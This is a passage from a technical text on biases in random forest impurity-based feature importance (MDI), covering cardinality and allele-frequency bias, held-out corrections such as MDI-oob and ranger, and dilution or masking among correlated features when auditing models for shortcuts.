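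The forest used the noise features, so they affected its predictions as well as the importance scores. At the strongest setting, the best possible rule would misclassify 30 percent of new cases, while the randomForest models misclassified 40 percent. Forests that chose features with significance tests misclassified 34 to 35 percent. A high MDI for a noise feature can therefore correctly indicate that the model splits on it often, even though the feature is unrelated to the label.

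Strobl and colleagues also found that bootstrap sampling adds to the bias. They ran chi-square tests on noise features in 1,000 simulated datasets, then drew a bootstrap sample from each and repeated the tests. The p-values, which should be spread evenly between 0 and 1, shifted towards 0, most of all for features with many categories. This happens because a bootstrap sample keeps the chance differences of the original sample and adds new ones of about the same size. The average $\chi^2$ of a noise feature with $k$ values therefore rises from $k-1$ to about $2(k-1)$, however large the dataset. In ordinary forests, the search for the best cut has a much stronger effect, which mostly hides this one.

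Nembrini, König and Wright (2018), in *The revival of the Gini importance?*, repeated the test on a larger scale, with 100 cases, forests of 50 trees and a million runs per simulation. Among ten noise features with 2 to 30 categories, MDI was again higher for those with more categories. In a mixed set of noise features, the binary ones scored lowest and the unordered and continuous ones highest, which matches the calculation for a single node.

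scikit-learn's *Permutation Importance vs Random Forest Feature Importance (MDI)* shows how easily this can mislead an analyst. It adds two random columns to the Titanic data before predicting who survived. The column `random_num` has a different value for every passenger, and `random_cat` has three possible values. The forest classifies all training cases and 81.4 percent of test cases correctly, so an analyst would have no reason to suspect a problem from its test accuracy. MDI ranks `random_num` among the most important features and gives `random_cat` a much lower but still positive score. Permutation importance, computed by shuffling columns in the test set, ranks sex and passenger class highest and gives both random columns scores close to zero.

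In the example, the developers attribute the gap between the two random columns to cardinality. They attribute the fact that both score above zero to a separate problem, the use of training data. They made the random columns themselves, so they knew that neither could be a shortcut, but an analyst who finds a real record number near the top of the list can't assume the same.

### Equal numbers of values, unequal frequencies

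Strobl and colleagues concluded that their findings do not apply to data in which all features are continuous or have the same number of categories. Many genetic studies seemed safe because they use single-nucleotide polymorphisms (SNPs), positions in the genome where people differ by one letter. Every SNP has three possible values, since each person has zero, one or two copies of the rarer letter.

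Boulesteix, Bender and colleagues (2011), in *Random forest Gini importance favors SNPs with large minor allele frequency*, showed that equal numbers of categories are not enough. They simulated 200 independent SNPs, 50 for each of four frequencies of the rarer letter, and grew forests of 500 trees on 100 datasets per setting. With 500 people and no informative SNPs at all, the median MDI rose from 0.58 at a frequency of 5 percent to 1.9 at 40 percent. (These scores are not normalised to sum to 1.)

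They then made eight of the SNPs informative. Each copy of the rarer letter multiplied the odds of disease by 1.5 for four SNPs and by 3 for the other four. The table shows the median MDI with 500 people.

| Frequency of the rarer letter | Noise | Odds × 1.5 | Odds × 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.51 | 0.63 | 1.5 |
| 10% | 0.76 | 0.95 | 3.0 |
| 25% | 1.3 | 1.8 | 5.9 |
| 40% | 1.6 | 2.2 | 7.7 |

A typical noise SNP with a frequency of 40 percent scored 1.6, more than a rare SNP that tripled the odds of disease. The ranking was no better with 10,000 people, where MDI placed every SNP with a frequency of 40 percent above every one at 5 percent, whatever their effects.

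The frequency of a letter does not change the distribution of $\chi^2$ in large samples, so it should not affect which SNPs are selected near the root of a tree grown on many cases. Boulesteix and colleagues confirmed this with 10,000 people. In about the first three layers of the trees, the forest selected SNPs of all four frequencies equally often. From the fourth layer on, it selected the common ones more and more often, and beyond about the 25th layer it almost never selected SNPs with frequencies of 5 or 10 percent. Trees with only one split gave almost unbiased scores.

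A column can have fewer distinct values within a node than in the full dataset. In a node with ten people, a rare SNP often has the same value for everyone, so the tree can't split on it. Similarly, a binary flag that marks 5 percent of cases at random is constant in about 60 percent of nodes with ten cases ($0.95^{10}$), while a flag that marks half of the cases is constant in 0.2 percent of them. A continuous column still has nine possible cuts in every such node.

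A preference for common values is less clearly a bias when the features are informative. A rare variant affects few people, and the factor $p_L\,p_R$ in the formula for the decrease reflects this. Boulesteix and colleagues acknowledge that the field has not agreed on what an importance score should measure in this case. But under any reasonable definition, noise should not score higher than a feature that triples the odds.

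Some geneticists nevertheless preferred MDI. Calle and Urrea recommended it because its rankings changed less than those of permutation importance when they altered the sample slightly. Nicodemus replied that the bias itself could produce this stability by putting common SNPs at the top in every sample. *Evaluation of random forests performance for genome-wide association studies* (2009) also supported MDI over permutation importance for a first screening of SNPs, but only one SNP with a true effect appeared in its list of frequently top-ranked SNPs. Reproducible rankings are therefore weak evidence that MDI has found the right features, because the same bias can rank a record number high in every rerun.

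### The effect of encoding

The number of values in a column often depends on how someone recorded the data. A hospital can store age in years or days, and admission time to the day or the second. Greater precision gives a tree more possible cuts to choose from, even if it adds no useful information. Similarly, Strobl and colleagues point out that the number of answer options on a questionnaire need not reflect the importance of the question.

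For unordered categories, analysts often use one-hot encoding, which replaces a column with one yes/no column per value. A code for ten hospitals becomes ten columns, each of which can only separate one hospital from the rest. This removes most of the advantage of having many values, but it also splits the code's importance among the ten columns.

Suppose the ten hospitals are equally large, and pneumonia rates are 70 percent in five of them and 30 percent in the other five. A single split on the original code can separate the two groups and lower the Gini index by 0.08. A split on one of the yes/no columns compares a hospital at 70 percent with the other nine at 47.8 percent, which lowers the index by only 0.009. With 100 patients, that is less than the 0.02 typical of a continuous noise feature. The tree would have to isolate the hospitals one after another to recover the full 0.08, and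 the chart would then show ten bars averaging 0.008.

One-hot encoding also changes how often hospital information is available for a split. Suppose that the table has 30 other features and that the number of columns drawn at each node is the square root of the total, rounded down. With the original code, a node draws 5 of 31 columns and includes the code 16 percent of the time. After one-hot encoding, it draws 6 of 40 columns and includes at least one of the ten hospital columns 85 percent of the time, though it can separate only the hospitals whose columns it has drawn.

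Since MDI is a sum, an analyst can add up the scores of the ten columns to get a score for the hospital code. Without this step, a chart of the top features may not show the code at all. But the total also includes the noise fitted with each column, so the cardinality bias partly returns. Nembrini and colleagues used a dataset with a similar split, in which each of 60 positions in a DNA sequence was coded as three yes/no columns, making 180 features. They looked for the boundary between two kinds of DNA segment, and their corrected version of MDI peaked at the columns around it. The columns for each position were next to each other and the researchers knew where to look, but a chart sorted by score would scatter those columns.

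Another option is to number the categories and treat them as an ordered column, as scikit-learn does in the Titanic example. With ten hospitals, the tree then has nine possible cuts instead of 511, which reduces the bias. But the numbering is usually arbitrary, for example alphabetical, and it can change the shortcut's score. If the hospital with the unusual referral pattern is number 5, the tree needs two cuts to isolate it, one on each side, and neither may reduce impurity much on its own. If that hospital is number 1, a single cut is enough.

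### Consequences for shortcut searches

Many shortcuts are binary, such as a flag for one site, a type of scanner or the presence of a form. With 100 cases and balanced labels, a flag that splits the cases evenly matches the best cut of a typical continuous noise feature only if the share of positive labels differs by about 20 percentage points between the two groups, for example 40 and 60 percent. If the flag marks only one case in ten, the gap must be about 33 points. At the root of a tree with 10,000 cases, an evenly split flag needs a gap of only two to three points, but the advantage of continuous noise features returns further down, where the nodes are small.

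A low rank is thus poor evidence that a model ignores a binary shortcut. This is especially true of a rare flag, which can strongly affect the predictions for one small site but still score low because few cases reach the splits that use it. MDI may rank such a flag below columns that contain no information about the label.

The bias instead inflates the scores of identifiers and timestamps, which makes their high scores hard to interpret. A record number may rank high because its many possible splits let the model fit noise (overfitting), because each hospital numbers its patients from its own block (a possible shortcut), or because staff assign a particular series of numbers after the diagnosis (leakage). Timestamps are just as ambiguous, since they can also be real shortcuts, as some network security audits have found. MDI does not distinguish between these explanations, so deleting the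 highest-ranked column may remove a harmless source of noise and leave the scanner flag in the model.

Ayad, Bonnier and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data*, list the overestimated importance of continuous features among the reasons practitioners may distrust a forest's scores. Comparisons are safer between features of the same kind, such as two binary flags that mark similar shares of the cases, because they have the same number of possible cuts and remain available for splitting to a similar depth. A scanner flag that scores several times as high as other flags of similar frequency deserves attention even if twenty continuous columns rank above it.

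## Scoring on the training data, and the corrected scores

Comparing features of the same kind avoids most of the cardinality bias, but useless features still score above zero. Two random flags that each mark half of the cases will have similar positive scores. The scores are positive because tree training uses the same labels to choose a split and to calculate its credit.

The credit for a split is never negative because the formula for the drop in the Gini index, $2\,p_L\,p_R\,(q_L-q_R)^2$, squares the difference between the two sides' shares of positive labels. A split therefore earns credit whichever side has the larger share. Suppose that a random flag divides ten patients into two groups of five, with three ill patients in one group and two in the other. The split earns $2 \times 0.25 \times 0.2^2 = 0.02$, although among new patients the difference is just as likely to go the other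 way. Li, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *A Debiased MDI Feature Importance Measure for Random Forests*, point out that cutting branches off a tree can therefore never raise a feature's MDI.

### How much credit noise features can collect

Li and colleagues derived a limit on the total. Let $G_0(T)$ be the sum of the MDI scores of all noise features in a tree $T$ grown on $n$ cases with $p$ features. If no tree is deeper than $d$ and every leaf holds at least $m$ cases, then

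$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sup_T G_0(T)\Big] \le C\,\frac{d\,\log(np)}{m}$$

where $C$ is a constant that the theorem leaves unspecified. The supremum covers every tree within these limits, so the bound applies to the worst tree that anyone could grow from the data, averaged over random datasets.

The proof counts the nodes in which a noise feature could appear to reduce variance. Each node is a box in the space of feature values, and trees of depth $d$ can produce at most $(np)^d$ boxes that contain different sets of cases. In any one box, the probability that a noise feature offers a large drop in variance shrinks exponentially with the size of the drop times the number of cases. Adding these probabilities over all boxes gives the factor $d\log(np)$, the logarithm of the number of boxes, divided by $m$. For categorical features with a limited number of values, $\log p$ replaces $\log(np)$, which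 agrees with the lower scores such features get in simulations.

The theorem assumes that the label is a bounded function of the relevant features plus Gaussian noise, and that every feature is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. It also assumes that the noise features are independent of one another and of the relevant features, which Li and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. Finally, the cases in each tree's sample must be independent. The theorem therefore covers forests that draw subsamples without replacement, but not forests that use the usual bootstrap samples, which contain duplicates.

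Li and colleagues also proved a lower bound for data with no relevant features. If $m \ge 36\log p + 18\log n$, the expected worst case is at least $\log p/(Cm)$, so the total credit for noise can fall as slowly as $1/m$. With 10,000 cases and 50 features, the condition requires leaves of at least 307 cases, far larger than in an ordinary forest.

In the extreme case where all features are noise and each leaf holds one case, the features divide up the entire variance of the labels. If 40 of 100 patients are ill, the noise features share a variance of 0.24, the same total that perfect predictors would share. The upper bound adds nothing here, since $d\log(np)$ is already about 184 for a tree of depth 14 with 10,000 cases and 50 features. It is more useful for showing how quickly the problem fades as leaves get larger. Li and colleagues expect the noise total to be very small once $m$ exceeds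 about $\sqrt n$. For a balanced tree with 10,000 cases, this means using leaves of about 100 cases or counting only the splits in the upper half of the tree.

Their simulation supports this advice. They generated 200 cases with one informative binary feature and four noise features, and grew forests of 300 trees. The noise features' scores dropped sharply when they raised the minimum leaf size from 1 to 50, and increased when they instead raised the maximum depth from 1 to 20.

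A NeurIPS 2019 reviewer of the paper noted that this matters most for random forests, because scikit-learn's gradient boosting limits trees to a depth of three by default. But the theorem does not directly cover boosting, where small amounts of spurious gain can add up over hundreds of trees.

### Grading splits with held-out cases

One remedy is to choose the splits with one set of labels and score them with another. In a random forest, each tree's out-of-bag sample already provides the second set.

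To use these cases, Li and colleagues rewrote MDI in terms of predictions. As a case moves down a tree, its predicted value changes from one node's average label to the next. The contribution $f_{T,k}(x_i)$ is the total change at the splits on feature $k$. In the example with 100 patients, the average label is 0.40 at the root. The split on oxygen saturation moves 40 patients up to 0.80, a contribution of +0.40, and the other 60 down to 0.133, a contribution of −0.267. Li and colleagues proved that MDI is the average product of contribution and label:

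$$\text{MDI}(k,T)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} f_{T,k}(x_i)\,y_i$$

Since 32 patients in the first group and 8 in the second are ill, the average is $(32 \times 0.40 - 8 \times 0.267)/100 = 0.107$. This is the drop in variance, which is half the 0.213 drop in the Gini index.

MDI-oob, the corrected score, keeps the contributions from training but averages the products of contribution and outcome over the out-of-bag patients. If the split on oxygen saturation works equally well for these patients, its score stays at 0.107. The random flag has contributions of +0.1 and −0.1. Illness is equally common on both sides of the flag's split among out-of-bag patients, so the products cancel out on average.

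Recalculating the drop in impurity on the out-of-bag cases is not enough. Suppose that the random flag's two groups had illness rates of 60 and 40 percent in training and 40 and 60 percent out of bag. The formula squares the difference between the two rates, so the split would again score 0.02 even though its prediction was wrong. MDI-oob gives the split −0.01 on the variance scale.

Zhou and Hooker (2019), in *Unbiased Measurement of Feature Importance in Tree-Based Methods*, also treat the bias as overfitting and use held-out cases. They prove that their measure gives a feature with no predictive power an expected score of zero, and they object that MDI-oob has no such guarantee and still leaves some bias. In their simulations, even with 1,000 cases and trees of at most five levels, ordinary MDI ranked a binary feature above four noise features only when its correlation with a binary label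 exceeded 0.2. At a correlation of 0.2, the rates of positive labels are already 60 percent in one group and 40 percent in the other. The bias remained even though Zhou and Hooker had one-hot encoded the categorical noise features and added up the scores of their columns.

Loecher (2020), in *Unbiased Variable Importance for Random Forests*, proposed a family of corrected impurities that penalise disagreement between training and held-out cases. If $p_{\text{in}}$ and $p_{\text{oob}}$ are a node's shares of positive labels in the two samples, and $G$ is the Gini index, the penalised impurity is

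$$\alpha\,G_{\text{oob}}+(1-\alpha)\,G_{\text{in}}+\lambda\,(p_{\text{oob}}-p_{\text{in}})^2$$

In *From unbiased MDI Feature Importance to Explainable AI for Trees*, Loecher (2020) showed that Zhou and Hooker's measure is the case $\alpha=0.5$, $\lambda=1$, and that MDI-oob belongs to the same family. For two classes, Zhou and Hooker's impurity simplifies to $p_{\text{in}}(1-p_{\text{oob}})+p_{\text{oob}}(1-p_{\text{in}})$. This is the probability that a random training case and a random out-of-bag case from the node have different labels, whereas the ordinary Gini index compares two training cases. If 20 percent of a node's training cases and 90 percent of its out-of-bag cases are positive, the ordinary out-of-bag Gini index is 0.18, which looks nearly pure, while Zhou and Hooker's impurity is 0.74.

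Loecher tested the penalised scores on the Titanic data, using a forest with only four features. MDI ranked the passenger ID third, above passenger class, and still did so after Loecher shuffled the IDs. Two of the penalised scores were practically zero for the ID. Loecher also added a shuffled copy of a continuous feature to a plant genetics dataset of 876 cases. The copy had the fourth-highest MDI of 44 features, but the stronger penalties reduced its score almost to zero.

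### How well the corrections find informative features

Li and colleagues compared the methods on simulated data with 1,000 cases and 50 features, where feature $j$ had $j+1$ possible values. Five of the ten features with the fewest values influenced the label, which is the hardest arrangement for MDI. A second test used measurements of 80 molecules at 3,912 places in the fruit fly genome, with simulated labels and shuffled noise features. The table gives the area under the ROC curve (AUC) for classification. Here, AUC is the probability that a random informative feature ranks above a random noise feature, so guessing gives 0.5.

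| Score | Simulated, full trees | Genomic, full trees | Simulated, leaves ≥ 100 | Genomic, leaves ≥ 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDI | 0.12 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| Out-of-bag impurity drop | 0.18 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.89 |
| MDI-oob | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| Zhou and Hooker | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| Shuffled copies (ranger) | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.76 |
| Conditional inference forest | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.90 |

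With fully grown trees, MDI ranked noise above signal 88 percent of the time in the simulated data, and the simple out-of-bag version was hardly better. Larger leaves improved MDI more than they improved any other score. But using them means training a different forest, which doesn't help an analyst who has to audit an existing one. That analyst could still leave out the deepest splits when summing the impurity decreases.

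Correcting the scores cannot recover a signal that the forest did not learn. In a regression version of the simulated test, the informative features explained only about 1 percent of the label's variance. With full trees, MDI-oob reached an AUC of 0.52 and Zhou and Hooker's measure reached 0.54.

The design of these tests also unfairly favours some scores. Loecher repeated the simulation for classification and got the best AUC, 0.92, from a version of the Zhou and Hooker case with a correction for small samples. But Loecher had found in the earlier paper that this correction made the scores of noise features depend on their number of categories again. All the informative features in the test have few values, so a score that is biased against features with many values will do very well.

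Even a score that averages zero for noise features can mislead in a single run. Loecher found that the corrected scores of noise features vary more when the features have many categories, because fewer cases fall into each category. A record number can therefore still rank near the top by chance. Corrected scores can also be too low for useful features. On the Titanic data, one of the penalised scores underrated age, because the many deep splits on age that failed on held-out passengers outweighed the useful ones. A timestamp that is a real shortcut could be underrated in the same way.

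MDI-oob also scores each tree on only about a third of the cases, which makes its rankings less stable. But it is fast to calculate. Li and colleagues' Python version took about 3.8 seconds on the simulated data, while scikit-learn took 1.4 seconds to grow the forest. R-universe's *Random Forest Prediction Decomposition and Feature Importance Measure* documents an R package that calculates it. Analysts should check which data their software uses, since NeuroData's *Oblique Random Forests* cites Li and colleagues for its importance scores but still warns that those scores come from training data.

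### Subtracting the score of a shuffled copy

Another approach estimates the undeserved credit and subtracts it. In 2008, Sandri and Zuccolotto proposed adding a shuffled copy of every feature to the table. A copy has the same values and frequencies as the original but no relation to the label, so any credit it receives must be bias. The corrected score is the average difference between the original $X_i$ and its copy $Z_i$ over $R$ forests:

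$$\text{corrected}(X_i)=\frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\big[\text{MDI}_r(X_i)-\text{MDI}_r(Z_i)\big]$$

For real data, they used 300 forests, each trained on twice the original number of columns. Nembrini and colleagues report that other researchers considered this infeasible for genetic studies with hundreds of thousands of features.

Nembrini and colleagues sped up the method by growing only one forest and never storing the shuffled copies of the features. Their version, in the R package ranger, shuffles the case numbers once. At each node, it draws candidates from $2p$ features, made up of the $p$ originals and their copies, which it produces by reading the originals in the shuffled order. Splits on an original feature add to its score, and splits on its copy subtract from it. In their simulations, the number of categories and the frequency of the rarer allele no longer biased the score, and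 the calculation took barely more time than ordinary MDI.

For a noise feature, the corrected score is symmetric around zero, so about half of all noise features have positive scores. This may explain the modest AUC of the ranger score in Li and colleagues' tests, and it makes a cut-off at zero useless for selecting features. Nembrini and colleagues therefore combine the score with a significance test. They mirror the negative scores around zero and use both halves as the distribution expected from noise. The test needs many noise features, as in a genetic study, and a hospital table with 20 columns has too few.

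The forest that produces these scores makes some of its splits on shuffled copies of the columns, so an analyst who wants good predictions has to grow a second forest without the copies. The corrected scores do not describe the second forest's splits.

### Changing the trees or refitting them

Conditional inference forests, available as `cforest` in R, prevent part of the bias while the trees are growing. Like Kim and Loh's trees, they select each feature with a significance test and stop splitting when no feature passes it. This reduces both the use of noise features and the scores those features get, and in Strobl and colleagues' simulation these forests made fewer errors than standard ones. They help only someone who can still choose the model, because their scores don't describe a standard forest that is already in use.

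*Integrating Random Forests and Generalized Linear Models for Improved Accuracy and Interpretability* (Agarwal, Kenney and colleagues, 2025) uses the fact that a tree is also a linear regression. Each split becomes an input with one value for cases on the left, another for cases on the right, and zero for cases that never reach the node. Ordinary least squares on these inputs reproduces the tree's predictions exactly. Agarwal and colleagues proved that a feature's MDI, divided by the variance of the label, is the training $R^2$ of the predictions that use only the inputs from that feature's splits. Their theorem extends to each feature the kind of relation Scornet had shown for the total of all scores.

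Their score, MDI+, replaces the weak parts of this regression. It adds the original feature as an input and penalizes large coefficients. It then predicts each case from one feature's inputs at a time, using coefficients estimated without that case, and compares the predictions with the labels using $R^2$ or another measure that suits the problem. The left-out case may still have been used to grow the tree, so training and grading are less strictly separated than in MDI-oob.

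Agarwal and colleagues tested MDI+ on four real datasets with simulated labels. It ranked the informative features more accurately than MDI, MDI-oob, permutation importance and TreeSHAP, often beating the next best score by more than 10 percent. In another simulation, with one informative binary feature among features with more values, MDI was the only method that failed to identify the informative feature. The researchers also predicted how 472 cancer cell lines would respond to 24 drugs from the activity of 5,000 genes, using 32 random splits into training and test data. For 22 of the drugs, MDI+ had the fewest different genes in its top ten across the splits. MDI-oob and permutation importance were significantly less stable, which the researchers attribute to these two methods using fewer cases.

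*Local MDI+* (Liang, Rewolinski and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to single cases. A feature's score for one case is the amount that its inputs add to or subtract from the refitted model's prediction. Across twelve datasets, models that used only the features selected by this score performed 10 percent better on average than models that used features selected by existing methods. The rankings also changed less when the researchers regrew the forest with another random seed, and the gains extended to boosted trees.

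Both scores describe the refitted regression rather than the original forest. Agarwal and colleagues recommend the regression as a better predictor, and it improved on the forest in 17 of the 18 drug-response tasks where the forest predicted reasonably well. They want MDI+ to reflect the population behind the data "rather than merely being a description of an algorithmic model", but an auditor usually needs a description of the model. The regression's penalty may shrink the coefficients for a record number almost to zero, while the forest in daily use keeps all its splits on that number.

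Foote and Krizanc (2025), in *TRIP*, propose a test for "biased feature importance scores" that addresses bias in permutation importance, not MDI. Shuffling a feature that depends on others can create impossible cases, such as a newborn with an adult's weight, which force the model to extrapolate. TRIP measures the average distance between each shuffled case and the training cases in the leaves it reaches, then compares this with the distance obtained by shuffling an added random feature. In simulations with two correlated features, those features had p-values between 0.0001 and 0.0002, while the independent features had median p-values above 0.5. The test fails when there are many features, because all distances become similar. It also would not flag a random record number, even one that MDI ranks near the top, because shuffling an independent feature creates no impossible combinations.

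### Corrected scores in a shortcut search

In the simulations used to test these corrections, a correction succeeds if it gives high scores to the features that generated the labels and low scores to all others. None of the simulations includes a feature whose relation to the label changes after training. A correction can still help find shortcuts by removing noise features from the top of the list. For example, a scanner flag that ranked below twenty meaningless continuous columns may then rank high enough to be noticed.

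But the correction cannot separate a shortcut from a core feature, because a shortcut also predicts the label in the out-of-bag cases. With plenty of data, $p_{\text{oob}}$ and $p_{\text{in}}$ are nearly equal in large nodes, so the penalty is close to zero and the corrected score is close to the ordinary one. In the earlier example with the shortcut S and the core feature C, a root split on S scores 0.320 with or without the correction. The correction doesn't remove leakage either, because the antibiotic prescription is also present in the out-of-bag records.

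The score changes if the held-out cases come from somewhere else. Suppose an analyst calculates MDI-oob for the same root split with labelled patients from a new region. If S has no relation to the label there, the score falls from 0.320 to zero. If S agrees with the label in only 10 percent of cases instead of 90, the score is −0.320. Used this way, the corrected score is a test for shortcuts, but it requires labels from the place of deployment, which analysts often lack when deciding whether to use a model.

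A meaningless identifier, such as a patient number, can keep a high corrected score if the table contains several rows per patient. Bootstrap sampling draws individual rows, so one of a patient's scans may be in a tree's training sample while another is out of bag. If both scans have the same label, the tree can use the patient number to predict it correctly. Holding out whole patients would remove this advantage.

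When each patient has only one row, the correction can instead mislead an audit by hiding an identifier that the model has memorised. Suppose a random record number raises the predicted probability of pneumonia by 0.10 for half of the new patients and lowers it by 0.10 for the rest, regardless of who is ill. These contributions cancel out when multiplied by the labels and averaged, so MDI-oob is zero. But the model still relies on the record number. If a patient's other features suggest a probability of 0.45, the record number changes it to either 0.55 or 0.35, which determines whether the model predicts pneumonia.

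Loecher observed this on the Titanic data using SHAP values, which divide each prediction among the features. On out-of-bag passengers, the values for the passenger ID vanished only after Loecher multiplied them by the labels before averaging. Loecher treats the unweighted values as biased, which makes sense if the goal is to learn whether the ID predicts survival. But the unweighted values are a better measure of what moves the forest's predictions.

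In a large forest, the effect on a new case may be small because different trees push its prediction in different directions. But in Strobl and colleagues' simulation, standard forests that split on noise features made clearly more errors than the best possible rule. For a patient in the training table, the trees trained on that patient all tend to push the prediction towards the recorded label. If someone applies the model to those patients again, its predictions will depend partly on memorised labels, and a score based on out-of-bag cases leaves out this dependence.

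A correction that improves feature selection can make the score describe the model less accurately. An auditor learns more from comparing the corrected and uncorrected scores. If a record-number column has a high MDI and an out-of-bag score near zero, the trees split on it often, but those splits don't improve predictions on new cases. The sensible response is to delete the column and retrain the forest, but an auditor who sees only the corrected score would leave it in.

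## How correlated features share or hide credit

Held-out cases and shuffled copies remove the credit features get for fitting noise, but they do not determine how a forest divides credit for a real signal among the columns that carry it. In a hospital table, the hospital code, ward, scanner type and patient's postcode may all reveal where a scan took place. Depending on the forest's settings, each column may get a small share of the credit (dilution), or one may get nearly all of it (masking).

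### Dilution

Suppose a shortcut column has an MDI of 0.32 and a core feature has 0.10. If the table instead holds eight near-copies of the shortcut, and the trees choose each of them equally often, each copy scores $0.32/8 = 0.04$. On a chart sorted by score, the core feature now ranks first, above all eight copies. But the copies' scores still total 0.32, more than three times the core feature's score, and the forest depends on the shortcut as much as before.

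Adding copies of a feature can raise the group's total importance while lowering each copy's score. In the earlier example with the shortcut S and the core feature C, a forest with one candidate feature per node gave S a score of 0.245 and C 0.105. With eight exact copies of S, a tree splits first on a copy of S eight times out of nine instead of half the time. The copies' total rises to $\frac{8}{9} \times 0.320 + \frac{1}{9} \times 0.170 = 0.303$, and C's score falls to 0.047. But each copy gets only 0.038, so C ranks first even though the forest's predicted class still always equals S.

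In *Classification with correlated features* (2011), Toloşi and Lengauer ran simulations in which the scores of features in a correlated group fell as the group grew, both in random forests and in several kinds of penalised linear model. They named this effect "correlation bias". If the group is large enough, every feature in it can look irrelevant even though the group predicts the label well. They were concerned with genomic data, where neighbouring measurements on a chromosome are often almost interchangeable.

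### From dilution to masking

Near-copies of a feature are rarely equally good, so at any node where all of them are candidates, the best one gets the split and the others get no credit. The number of candidate features per node therefore determines whether a forest spreads credit across the copies or leaves most of them with little.

Suppose that the eight copies have a fixed order of quality and that $K$ of them are among the candidates at the root, where a split on any copy lowers the impurity by about 0.32. The copy in place $r$ wins if the node draws it along with $K-1$ worse ones, which has the probability

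$$\frac{\binom{8-r}{K-1}}{\binom{8}{K}}$$

For the best copy, this is simply $K/8$. The table shows the average score that each copy gets from the root.

| Copies among the candidates | Best copy | Second | Third | Worst | Total of all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.080 | 0.069 | 0.057 | 0 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 0.160 | 0.091 | 0.046 | 0 | 0.32 |
| 8 | 0.320 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.32 |

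With one or two copies among the candidates, the core feature at 0.10 ranks above all eight. With three, the best copy overtakes it at 0.12. Changing one setting can thus move a shortcut column from below the core feature to the top of the chart, while the forest's predictions barely change. (The calculation leaves out the small amounts that copies can collect further down, where one copy may correct another's errors.)

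Louppe measured the same gradual shift on the seven-segment display. The upper-left light had an importance of 0.583 bits with one candidate per node, 0.663 with two, 0.757 with four and 0.799 with all seven. Over the same settings, the top light fell from 0.414 to 0.362, 0.309 and 0.306. Most of the change occurred between one and four candidates.

A forest with default settings tends to dilute credit among correlated features when the table has many columns. With 100 columns, scikit-learn draws ten candidates at each node. If eight of the columns are copies of a shortcut, the candidates include exactly one copy 40 percent of the time and two or more only 18 percent of the time. When only one copy is drawn, it doesn't compete with the others, so even a poor copy may get the split.

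Boosted trees tend towards masking, because scikit-learn's gradient boosting and XGBoost both consider every column at every node by default. The first tree splits on the best copy of the shortcut, and because the learning rate leaves most of the signal unexplained, the next trees usually split on the same copy. A gain chart may show one of eight shortcut columns near the top and the other seven near zero. If the analyst deletes the top column and retrains, the second-best copy takes its place. This complicates any audit that removes the top-ranked features, as researchers have done with a monitor for language models.

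### Experiments with correlated features

Most controlled experiments on correlated features measured permutation importance, so their scores do not carry over directly to MDI. In *Variable selection using Random Forests*, Genuer, Poggi and Tuleau-Malot (2010) simulated 100 cases with two classes and 200 features, six of them informative. They added 1, 10 or 20 noisy copies of the most important feature, each correlated at 0.9 with the original, and grew forests of 2,000 trees with 100 candidate features per node.

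The importance of the original feature's group fell steadily as the number of copies grew, while the three informative features outside the group kept their scores. With 20 copies, the highest score in the group was still about a third of what the original feature had scored alone, far more than an equal share. One likely reason is that the original was a candidate at almost half of the nodes and could often give a better split than its copies. Even the weakest features in the group remained distinguishable from noise.

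Copies of a feature can also push other informative features down a ranking. When Genuer and colleagues added ten copies each of two features, copies took six of the first ten places. The two weakest informative features had ranked fifth and sixth among the originals but fell to 15th and 25th, where an analyst who looked only at the top ten would have missed them.

In *Conditional variable importance for random forests*, Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2008) seemed to find the reverse, that correlated features score too high. They simulated an outcome as a weighted sum of twelve features plus noise. The first four features had pairwise correlations of 0.9 and coefficients of 5, 5, 2 and 0. The next four were independent, with coefficients of −5, −5, −2 and 0, and the last four did not affect the outcome. Over 500 repetitions, the correlated features had much higher permutation importance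 than independent features with coefficients of the same size. The gap was widest when each node considered few candidate features.

Nicodemus, Malley and colleagues (2010), in *The behaviour of random forest permutation-based variable importance measures under predictor correlation*, repeated this design with 2,000 cases and forests of 5,000 trees. The fourth feature has a coefficient of zero, but its correlation with the outcome was about 0.79 because it is a proxy for the other three. An independent feature with a coefficient of −5 had a correlation of only −0.36. The root split evaluates each feature separately, so it can favour the feature with no effect of its own over the one with a large effect.

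The apparent conflict with dilution comes from the design. The four correlated features have effects in the same direction, so correlation strengthens their combined signal. Together they contribute 135 of the outcome's total variance of about 189, whereas the independent features with equally large coefficients contribute 54. Genuer and colleagues instead added columns that contained little new information, so more columns shared roughly the same signal.

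Nicodemus and colleagues also resolved a disagreement about which features forests prefer. With three or eight candidate features per node, the trees chose correlated features more often at the root. Over all splits, they chose the strong independent features slightly more often, because splitting on one correlated feature leaves less for the others to explain. When no feature was related to the outcome, correlation raised permutation importance by only about 0.014. An earlier study by Nicodemus and Malley had found that MDI was biased even in this case.

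*A Random Forest Guided Tour* (2015), a survey of the theory, cites experiments by Archer and Kimes in which both permutation importance and MDI performed worse as correlation increased. Strobl and colleagues cite the same experiments more favourably, because MDI could identify the influential feature in a correlated set in many settings. The two readings are compatible, since finding the strongest feature in a group is easier than comparing its score with that of an unrelated feature. Searching for shortcuts requires that comparison.

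Whether a high score for a feature like the fourth one is an error depends on the question being asked. Strobl and colleagues mention a study of hospitals in which complication rates after surgery were associated with death rates, but the association disappeared once the researchers accounted for the severity of patients' illnesses. Complication rates would be a misleading explanation of the deaths, but a forest may still split on them. *On the term ‘interaction’ and related phrases in the literature*, a letter about random forests, calls high importance for such features "not outright wrong", since there are several concepts of importance for correlated features. For an auditor, the high score is useful if the forest uses the column, even if the column has no effect of its own on the outcome.

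### Scoring features in groups

The simplest remedy is to sum the scores of the whole group, as with the one-hot columns of a hospital code. The grouped importance of the eight copies is 0.32, whether the credit is spread evenly or falls entirely on one copy. The sum requires no retraining, so the analyst can compute it for a forest already in use.

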